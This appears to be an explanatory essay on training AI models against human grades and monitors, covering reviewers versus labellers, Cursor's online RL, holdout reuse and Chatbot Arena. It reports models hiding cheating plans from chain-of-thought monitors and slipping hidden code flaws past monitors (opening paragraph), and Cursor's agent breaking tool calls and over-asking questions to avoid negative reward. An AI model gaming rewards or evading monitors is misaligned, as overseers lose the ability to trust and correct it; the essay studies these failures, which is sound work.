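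Other experiments also suggest that the result depends on what the test checks. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read the reasoning that a model wrote before acting and penalised plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped making its plans obvious, which was enough to avoid the penalty because the monitor couldn't see its actions. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded a model for putting hidden flaws in code without alerting monitors. The model used its reasoning to get past a monitor that saw only the code, and past another that also read the reasoning. When it had to get past both at once, reasoning no longer helped. Training on a test is probably safer when a model would need more than one method to fool it.

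### From tests to human grades

A person normally grades one answer at a time, while MacDermott's test evaluates a whole model. To reject models based on human grades, a developer would collect many grades for each model and set a pass mark. Using many grades would make the decision on each model fairly reliable, except for errors that the graders share.

It is also hard to reserve human judgement for the final test, because most chatbots have already learned from human preferences by the time people evaluate them. The 10% false pass rate in MacDermott's example is for models that nobody trained on the test. If earlier training on human approval had raised that rate to 50%, a model that passed would have a 17% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. Hiring new graders doesn't solve this if they share the earlier graders' weaknesses, as the users in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update probably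 did. Rejecting models that fail can still help, but developers should measure the graders' errors on models already trained on human approval.

Cundy and Gleave's experiment resembles human grading in how a model could fool the detector. The detector read each answer through the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could fool it only by choosing different words, not by changing its own internal workings. A model fools a person who reads its answers in the same way.

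In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, graders caught 59% of the wrong answers before training. A lie detector with that detection rate would have been near or below the point at which GRPO produced mostly lies. The comparison is loose, because that point depends on the data and people don't follow a fixed rule. Graders may notice that every answer has begun to use the same vague phrasing, and mark the answers down even if they can't say which part is false.

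## When reviewers become labellers

The graders in these experiments could mark an answer down, but they couldn't stop a model from acting. A programmer who works with a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, can often stop it. If the agent proposes deleting a folder of old tests, the programmer can click "reject" to keep the folder. This makes the programmer a reviewer, someone whose judgement can stop, change or escalate what a system does. If the company that makes the agent trains on that click, the judgement is also a label.

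A labeller in the strict sense only supplies training data and has no power over how anyone uses the system. Many jobs combine parts of both roles, and five questions help to separate them. The answers below describe typical arrangements:

| | Programmer approving an agent's edit | Content moderator checking an automatic filter | Hired annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The programmer | The platform, in a written policy | The developer, in guidelines |
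| Who picks the cases? | The agent, by what it proposes | The filter, and users who report posts | The developer |
| What can the person stop? | The edit | The post, or its removal | Nothing |
| What happens to a dissenting verdict? | It takes effect at once | It takes effect, unless an appeal reverses it | Other annotators may outvote it |
| What does the verdict change? | The code, and the agent if the company trains on it | The post, and the filter if the platform trains on it | The model, or its test score |

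The programmer and the moderator are reviewers because they have the power to stop something, and they keep that power when a system is trained on their verdicts. But the training may change how well they use it, because the system they review will have learned from their earlier decisions.

The other answers affect what a verdict means once it becomes data. A programmer may reject an edit because it is wrong or ugly, or because the plan has changed. All three are good reasons to stop the edit, but the click doesn't record which one applied. An annotator's guidelines narrow the possible reasons, so the annotator's verdicts are easier to interpret as labels, even though they don't block any edits.

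### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of training on users' decisions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change while they type. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it. Showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

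$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49, so users would get as much help as before with fewer interruptions.

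*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with it, and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights and runs separate tests to check that nothing important has got worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions in a day.

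The cycle is fast because the training algorithm works best on responses written by the same model it is updating. In a slower cycle, it would learn from an older version's responses, which Jackson and colleagues say would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These figures come from the company itself, which gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards. An edit that stays in the code isn't necessarily a good one, since it can contain a security flaw that nobody notices for years.

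The training also taught Composer to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and a tool call fails if it is written incorrectly. Cursor at first discarded examples with these failed calls from the training data. Composer then began to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

Jackson and colleagues describe the model as having figured this out and broken the calls deliberately, but ordinary training could produce the same behaviour without a plan. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. If the developer throws away the examples with broken calls, training never penalises those calls, and they gradually make up a larger share of the model's attempts. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

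Clarifying questions caused a harder problem. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and the agent learned to ask a question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't penalise every question, since asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

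### The edits nobody judges

When an agent asks a question to avoid a risky edit, the programmer never gets to judge that edit. Suppose people give an agent 100 tasks, of which 70 are easy and 30 are hard. It gets 90% of easy edits and 40% of hard ones right, and programmers approve exactly the right ones. Then training teaches it to ask a question on 25 of the hard tasks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
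| Easy edits approved | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Hard edits approved | 12 of 30 | 2 of 5 |
| All edits approved | 75 of 100 (75%) | 65 of 75 (87%) |

The approval rate rises by 12 points even though the agent writes no better code and users get ten fewer good edits. The reviewers have made no mistakes, and looking more carefully at each edit wouldn't reveal the problem, because it lies in the edits they didn't see.

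Statisticians call a version of this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Someone testing a program that recommends whom to release therefore has outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, who aren't a random sample of all defendants.

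A programmer's decisions create the same gap. After accepting an edit, the programmer can run the code and may later find a bug. After rejecting one, they usually don't find out whether it would have worked, so wrongly rejected edits are harder to discover than wrongly accepted ones. In Cursor's case, the agent in training also influences which edits reach the programmer, whereas the program under test in the bail example has no influence over the judges' past decisions.

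A developer could try to correct for the missing cases by giving the remaining ones more weight. In the example, counting each of the five hard edits six times restores the original mix and gives the correct approval rate of 75%. But that figure depends heavily on five edits. If one more of them had been good, the estimate would have been 81%. If the agent avoided every hard edit, the developer would have none to reweight.

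That second situation helps explain why the usual corrections can fail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard methods for correcting a biased sample often don't work on selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. If judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, more detailed records of those defendants won't reveal what they would have done after release.

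Software developers can have the agent write the edits it would have avoided, in a copy of the project where mistakes do no harm, and ask people to judge a random sample. Courts mostly have no equivalent option. In the example, this check would have shown that the agent was still right on only 40% of hard tasks. But it takes extra time, and programmers have little reason to review edits they don't intend to use.

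### How the double role can weaken a review

Training on reviewers' decisions changes which cases people see, and it also favours whatever reviewers approve. As earlier sections explained, training on a person's judgements can make that person's errors more common. When the person is a reviewer, each mistaken approval also lets an action go ahead that should have been stopped. If the graders in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment had been reviewers, the wrong programs they accepted would have gone into use.

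Frequent updates add to the difficulty. A programmer who works with an agent for a few weeks learns where it tends to go wrong and checks those places first. If the agent changes several times a day, that knowledge may go out of date without the programmer noticing. Most of Cursor's updates are probably too small to matter from one day to the next, but small changes in the same direction add up.

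Another objection is that training averages out dissent. A programmer who rejects an edit stops it, whatever other people think. As training data, that rejection is one judgement among many, and its influence depends on the reward. Under Tab's simplified reward, a suggestion that 30% of users accept and 70% reject still earns 0.05 on average, so training encourages the model to show it. This makes sense for suggestions that people can easily ignore, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether an agent may delete a database.

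A developer can set a different threshold. If an approval earns *a* and a rejection costs *b*, the average reward is positive when the share of people who approve is greater than

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

With Tab's numbers, the threshold is 25%. For training to discourage any action that more than 1 in 100 reviewers reject, a rejection would have to count 99 times as much as an approval. That weighting would also make the agent extremely cautious and give careless or malicious rejections far more influence.

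Averaging gives everyone's objection equal weight unless the developer weights some people more heavily. If five security specialists reject a kind of edit that 995 other programmers accept, the specialists may be the only ones who have seen the flaw. Similarly, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, although in that case people rather than an algorithm weighed the evidence.

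Averaging can make ratings more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, because some mistakes were isolated and the vote cancelled them. A developer who treated every lone objection as correct would train on many mistakes. Averaging is therefore often a good way to make labels, but it often doesn't suit a reviewer's warning, which someone may need to investigate.

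The third complaint concerns volume. Jackson and colleagues note that rewards from real users are noisy, so training needs large batches of them. If one programmer studies ten edits closely and another approves 200 at a glance, the careful programmer supplies less than 5% of their combined verdicts. If every verdict has the same weight, the agent learns mainly which edits get approved at a glance.

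This can happen without the company putting pressure on its reviewers, but a company that needs their data has an incentive to make approval quick. A warning that slows people down may prevent some bad edits but also reduce the number of verdicts. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, so users will give feedback less often and will judge finished results. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be clearer than reactions to single edits. It might also be harder to give carefully, because programmers will have to check several hours of work at once.

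### Why companies train on reviews anyway

If programmers keep rejecting the same mistake and the agent never learns from it, the company is wasting their effort. People oversee a system partly to correct it, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists retraining as one way to intervene. If training also leads the agent to make fewer bad edits, there are fewer for a tired reviewer to miss, so training can reduce harm even if it makes reviewers less reliable.

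Suppose an agent makes ten bad edits in a week and the reviewer misses 30% of them, so three get through. Training might have either of these effects:

| | Bad edits | Share missed | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |
| Large improvement | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Small improvement | 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 |

The reviewer has become worse at spotting bad edits in both cases. The large improvement more than makes up for this, but the small one leaves users worse off. For users to be no worse off, the number of bad edits would have to fall to six.

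In real time, the company sees only the third number in each row, and the number of rejections falls either way. Fewer rejections could mean a better agent, a less reliable reviewer or both. To tell these apart, someone has to find the bad edits that the reviewer approved, perhaps by tracing later faults back to the edits that caused them.

Cursor's best argument for training on real users is that they notice faults that simulations miss. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward just gets a higher score. They write that real users, who are trying to get something done, are "less forgiving", so an attempt to exploit the reward becomes "a bug report".

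This is true of faults that users can see. A programmer will notice if the agent keeps asking pointless questions. But the company found that problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and the reward had been encouraging the questions. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward captures what users want, but the two failures they report happened because it didn't.

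Each new version also has to pass Cursor's separate tests before release, which gives the company some protection against faults that users wouldn't notice in five hours. The strength of that protection depends on what the tests cover and how often the company changes its training to pass them.

### One signal for training and monitoring

Jain, Bridgers and their colleagues at Google DeepMind see the double use as a reason to improve the judgements. They want to combine people and AI into a single oversight signal for "model training, evaluation, and monitoring" that is stronger than either could provide alone. If one set of judgements serves all three purposes, making it more accurate should help with each.

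Jain and colleagues tested the idea on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. An AI system searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of its usable ratings that agreed with the majority. It was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the human majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

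Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence as well made them rely on it too much. As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm.

People judge only the cases this method selects, so it creates a selective labels problem of its own. The accuracy figures imply that the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, including about 111 of the 280 it was unsure about. The other 125 or so errors, slightly more than half, would never reach a person. A developer who trained a model on the combined ratings would include those errors in the training data, and a monitor that used the same method would miss them again.

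A follow-up that Rishub Jain also worked on had less encouraging results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The majority or most common answer in a group of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet's answer was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the group was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78.0% of the time.

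No method the team tried came close to that. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two throughout, even after picking the rule that did best on the test questions. Helping people with AI had a more worrying effect:

| Kind of help | Human accuracy overall | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
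|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers with reasons, from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Task split into parts, many filled in by Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people's overall accuracy rose by two points, but they caught about 40% fewer of the model's mistakes. That result might please a developer who wanted better labels, but not someone relying on people to catch the model's mistakes. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the suggested answers and to 84.9% with the divided tasks.

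The most likely reason is anchoring, since people saw the model's answers before giving their own. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the changes. They also chose questions that current models often get wrong, and in two of the eight datasets the assistants couldn't search the web but the models they were compared with could. They didn't test the evidence-only help that had worked for Jain and colleagues. Still, the results show why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to whether a signal is good enough for all three purposes, since monitoring needs people to be right when the model is wrong and training mostly needs labels that are right on average.

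### Google's search raters

Google has for years used human ratings both to measure its search engine and to train it. At the time of its antitrust trial in 2023, about 16,000 people rated search results for the company, following guidelines of roughly 160 pages. These raters are closer to hired annotators than to reviewers, because a low score doesn't remove a page from anyone's results.

The court record in *United States v. Google* shows that the company uses raters' scores for both training and evaluation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explains in its remedies opinion that RankEmbed, an AI model that helps find and rank pages, relies on search logs and on raters' scores, which Google also uses to measure the quality of its results. A U.S. Department of Justice document on Google's ranking signals gives "label data from human raters" as an example of the data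 used to build most of those signals. Neither description makes clear whether Google keeps the scores for some searches out of training so that it can test on them.

Using the ratings for both training and evaluation hasn't obviously ruined them. The court found that RankEmbed had contributed directly to Google's lead in quality over its competitors. Google also found evidence outside the ratings in experiments where people used search more when the raters' scores improved. Those experiments covered only a limited range of scores, so the relationship might not hold if Google pushed the scores much higher.

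Raters' scores also compensate for a weakness in clicks. People click on sensational headlines even when the page is poor, so a search engine trained only on clicks would tend to promote such pages. A rater who has read the guidelines can mark them down, but has only a few minutes to understand a subject that the searcher may have known for years. Using both kinds of judgement without combining them into a single score gives Google a chance to notice when they disagree.

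### What an overseer needs

According to Sterz and colleagues in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains these conditions more plainly. The person must be able to influence the system in ways that matter for their goals, and must know enough about the system, the possible interventions and their consequences. They must also act autonomously, stay attentive and intend to do the job well.

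Influence through training is a weak substitute for the power to stop something. A programmer who can reject an edit has causal power over it, whereas an annotator has some influence over the next model. The annotator can't use that influence to prevent any particular harm, and a single verdict may make no noticeable difference.

Training on a reviewer's decisions makes the other conditions harder to meet. The programmer's knowledge of the agent goes out of date as the agent changes, and a programmer who doesn't know that the company trains on rejections doesn't know all the consequences of rejecting an edit. Attention is hard to sustain when approvals become routine. Most programmers intend to finish their own project. They have no particular reason to think about how their approval will affect other people's projects, and nobody has asked them to.

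Telling programmers about the training would make them better informed but might change their verdicts. Someone who dislikes an agent's style could reject working code to discourage that style. A user can legitimately want this, but the rejection would no longer mean that the edit was unsafe or wrong.

The power to choose also seems to affect how people see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between their actions and the drone's crash than those who had one. These findings are about how people felt, not how well they oversaw the drone. But if a company keeps someone in the process mainly for their labels, and they can't prevent anything, they may reasonably stop feeling responsible for the outcome.

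The EU's AI Act deals with parts of this problem. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their outputs and stop them. The article doesn't forbid training on the overseers' decisions. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system uses later.

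The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Suppose a system ranks 200 applicants, a recruiter interviews the top 20, and the system is then trained on the recruiter's hiring decisions. The recruiter can reject anyone on the shortlist, so a human does control part of the decision. But if the system ranks a good applicant 150th, the recruiter never meets that person and the training data contain no sign of the mistake. Article 14 alone might not cover this problem, but Article 15 requires the developer to address the feedback loop. Coding agents generally fall outside the high-risk categories, so neither article would normally apply to a product like Cursor's.

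These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

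The same questions apply to the outside evaluators AI companies have promised to admit. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding independent evaluators in the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

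A promise of access doesn't determine whether a company may train on what the evaluators find. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model reports failed software tests as passed. The company should fix the fault, but it could do so in different ways. It could find the part of its training that rewarded false reports and change it. Or it could add the evaluator's test cases and verdicts to the training data. The evaluator would then need new cases to find out whether the model had become honest or had only learned to pass the old ones.

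Whether a company's in-house evaluators are reviewers or labellers depends as much on their power as on how their findings are used. They are reviewers if they can delay a release, or warn someone who can, even if the company also learns from their reports. If their verdicts go only to the team that trains the model, they are doing a labeller's job.

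## Keeping some human grades out of training

An evaluator needs new cases once the existing ones have been used in training. To provide them, a developer can hold back prompts, graders, or the extra time and knowledge that careful grading takes. This choice determines which errors the test can find.

### What to hold back

Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot on the grades of ten physicians. Physicians then grade the original and the trained model under four sets of conditions, with these invented results:

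| Conditions of the test | Original model passes | Trained model passes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, same physicians | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| New prompts, same physicians | 60% | 84% | 24 points |
| New prompts, new physicians | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| New prompts, an hour of checking per answer | 50% | 58% | 8 points |

Six points of the gain disappear with new prompts, so the model had partly memorised what to say to particular questions. Another four disappear with new physicians, because the model had picked up habits, perhaps a certain layout, that pleased the original ten but don't matter to other physicians. The new physicians are also stricter, since they pass fewer of the original model's answers, so the developer should compare gains rather than pass rates. This requires keeping the original model available for grading.

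The largest drop, 12 points, comes when physicians have an hour to look up every claim. It reflects errors that both groups of hurried physicians make, such as trusting a confident tone, and that a third group working at the same speed would also make. To find such errors, a developer needs people with more time or better tools, criteria missing from the old rubric, or real outcomes. Outcomes are the hardest to use because they arrive late and most constipated babies recover regardless of what a chatbot told their parents, so a developer would need many cases to see a difference.

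Careful checks take a long time, so developers can't do many of them. With 100 hour-long checks for each model, the margin of error on the last gain would be about 14 points, and the developer couldn't be sure that the model had improved at all.

### InstructGPT's separate graders

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, it kept some prompts and some people out of training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, divided the prompts by customer, so no customer supplied prompts for both training and testing. They took at most 200 prompts from each customer and removed those that shared a long opening. A random split would have been weaker because customers often send many versions of one prompt, and some versions would have ended up in both the training and test data.

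About 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, wrote the example answers and made the comparisons used to train InstructGPT. The same team did the main evaluation and preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. This evaluation used new prompts, but it did not test whether people whose preferences were not used in training would also prefer InstructGPT.

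Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of people in their training data 72.4% of the time and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when predicting the choices of people outside their training data.

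This is fairly good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't just learned the individual preferences of 40 contractors. It provides little evidence about errors that most contractors make, because the second group came from the same vendors and judged the same kind of outputs. Ouyang and colleagues also call the experiment preliminary.

InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when grading during training, but for the final evaluation the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An answer that the training grades would have rewarded can therefore fail the final evaluation. On tasks where the answer should use only a text that the customer supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors can check these answers against the text, so a confident tone is less likely to mislead them.

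### Two reward models from one dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split about 140,000 human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained language models to score well on one reward model and held back the other, using it only for measurement.

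The two scores agreed closely until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one, because the language model had begun to exploit errors that the other reward model didn't share. Larger reward models were more robust.

Measuring this way requires no new human grades, because the second reward model can score any number of outputs. But it catches only errors specific to one sample of comparisons. Bai and colleagues warn that the two reward models may fail in the same way, and their description of the data gives a reason to expect it. Roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the team chose whom to keep working with, so the same people's habits probably influenced both halves. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Both reward models could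 learn that preference, and their scores would still agree while the language model filled its answers with dead links that a person could detect in seconds by clicking on them.

The team also had crowdworkers compare versions of the model saved during training. The versions improved, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Some of that gap came from a difference in test conditions rather than from reward hacking. The reward model had scored single replies to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the versions under test. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the gap disappeared. A developer who tests a model under conditions that differ from training can easily mistake the effect of those conditions for a fault in the model.

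The team collected comparisons to measure its models and later added them to the training data. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a comparison can fairly test the current model and then help train the next one, provided that people supply new comparisons for the next test. In the last phase of the project, the team gave crowdworkers new models roughly every week, so it had a steady supply of new comparisons.

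### Picking a winner by luck

Reserved grades can lose their value even if nobody trains on them. Imagine that a developer has 20 models, all equally good, and each would pass 60% of the time if people could grade endlessly many outputs. People grade 100 outputs from each. By chance, some models will get 55 passes and others 65, and the developer picks the highest. On average, the winner's lead over its true pass rate is about

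$$m_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the true pass rate, *n* is the number of outputs people grade for each model, and *m_k* is the average of the highest of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 models, *m_k* is about 1.87. The square root comes to 4.9 points, so the winner will appear to be about 9 points better than it is, with a pass rate of 69%. With 400 outputs per model, the lead shrinks to about 4.6 points.

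Choosing this model does no harm, because the others are no better, but the 69% overstates its quality. If people grade 100 new outputs from it, it will average 60%. The remedy is to choose with one set of grades and report results from another. Ouyang and colleagues did this when they chose among versions of their first-stage model by a reward model's score on one set of prompts and kept a separate set for the test.

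Real candidates differ in quality, so selection finds some real improvement along with luck. If the 20 models' true pass rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner of a test with 100 outputs per model will score about 10.7 points above average but really be about 2.9 points better. With 400 outputs per model, it will score about 7.2 points above average and really be about 4.3 points better. This is the regressional effect from the discussion of Goodhart's law. Selecting models by a test is still reasonable, as long as nobody reports the winning score as a measurement of the winner's true pass rate.

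### Asking the same test many questions

A developer who uses the same reserved grades repeatedly can do much more damage than one who uses them once to pick a winner. Suppose a developer tests 101 automatic graders, all guessing at random, against 100 reserved human verdicts, half of them passes, and sees only how often each grader agrees with those verdicts. The best grader will agree about 62% of the time. But if the developer reverses the verdicts of every grader that scored below 50% and lets all 101 vote, the majority will match the reserved verdicts about 79% of the time, while still being right only half the time on new outputs.

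Someone who tries a hundred small changes to a grader's instructions, keeping those that raise its score against the held-out human grades and undoing those that lower it, is using those grades much as training would, even if they would never train on them deliberately.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues propose the reusable holdout, a way to ask many questions of reserved data safely. The developer may study the training data freely but can reach the reserved data only through a program. When the developer asks how often a grader agrees with people, the program calculates the figure on both sets. If the two figures are close, it returns the one from the training data, and the developer learns almost nothing new about the reserved verdicts. Otherwise, it returns the reserved figure with a little random noise added.

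In the example, the program would treat a difference of less than, say, 20 points as close. All 101 graders would usually pass that check, so the developer would see only their scores on the training data. A majority vote built from those scores would match the training data 79% of the time and the reserved verdicts 50% of the time. The program would report the difference, and the developer would learn that the vote was worthless.

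The protection runs out eventually. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad ideas the method can handle grows with the square of the size of the reserved set. The paper also proposes a stricter version that gives only yes or no answers. Small sets are also noisy. With 100 verdicts on each side, chance alone often produces differences of ten points, so the program needs a wide tolerance and would miss a grader whose agreement was inflated by 15 points. The method suits someone with many thousands of labels much better than a hospital with a few hundred grades from physicians.

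### Why old image tests held up

A test can remain useful after years of repeated use. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collections for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they report that classifiers were less accurate on the new images. However, each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. If overuse had caused the drop, newer classifiers should have lost the most, because their developers had had more time to fit the old test. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that the old tests had still identified the better classifiers.

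*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers model similarity as an explanation. When models make mostly the same mistakes, luck raises or lowers their scores together, so it does less to separate them. If the results of any two of the 20 models in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.75, the winner's lucky lead would fall from 9 points to 4.6. The paper also cites an argument by Blum and Hardt that a test wears out more slowly when people check only whether they have beaten the previous best.

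A larger test set also helps. CIFAR-10's has 10,000 images, and with that many outputs the luckiest of 20 equally good models would lead by less than one point.

These results are reassuring about reuse, but they offer little reassurance to a developer who relies on a few hundred human grades. An earlier study of CIFAR-10 by the same method, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), left open whether tests of other tasks, such as language modelling, would hold up as well under reuse. Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot can also produce an answer that persuades the person grading it to accept a mistake. And because the researchers copied the original procedure closely, the new labels would tend to repeat any mistake that the procedure encouraged. A new test built in the same way as the old one can reveal overuse of the old test, but not errors that both tests share.

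### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena should be hard to overfit, because its users keep submitting new prompts and casting new votes on pairs of anonymous answers. The site uses the votes to compute a score for each model, and a model that leads another by 100 points has about a 64% chance of winning a vote between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million votes and found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

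The paper and LMArena, the company that runs the site, disagree about how much a company gains from this by luck alone. The paper gives two figures from its simulation, an increase of about 100 points with ten versions in one place and about 50 points with twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the plot behind the larger figure involved no votes and showed only the highest of several draws from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper now describes a simulation with votes, so the smaller figure may be a correction that the researchers didn't carry over to the summary. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

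In the researchers' experiment on the site, scores had margins of error of about 20 points. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been identical and had similar margins, the formula for picking a winner gives a rough estimate that the luckiest would have scored 20 points too high. That would raise its apparent chance of winning a vote only from 50% to 53%, but many models on the leaderboard are just a few points apart.

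The experiment used two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that may publish the higher score can rank above those four models through noise alone.

LMArena's better reply is that voting continues after release, so a lucky early score matters less over time. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that would require the site to publish every score and limit a company to testing perhaps three versions at a time. Calculating the public score only from votes cast after release would remove the luck completely,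 without limiting how many versions anyone tests.

Fresh votes don't remove the rest of the advantage. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. A company that tests many versions finds the one that Arena's voters like best, and new voters will probably like it too. The operators see this as the purpose of the site, and The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps companies "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". They are right if a company wants to satisfy the voters' preferences. But if voters are swayed by flattery, fresh votes won't reveal it, just as OpenAI's user trial didn't reveal the problem with the GPT-4o update.

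Companies can also train on what they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. To see what such data are worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users:

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
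|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objects that a language model judged the test, ArenaHard, with no human votes. ArenaHard's past rankings have closely matched the site's, with a correlation of 98.6%, but for reasons given earlier, a match among existing models may not hold for one trained on this kind of data. The researchers interpret the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a sign that the model had become fitted to Arena without improving in general. But it may have become better at answering the sort of question that Arena's users ask, a real skill that MMLU doesn't measure.

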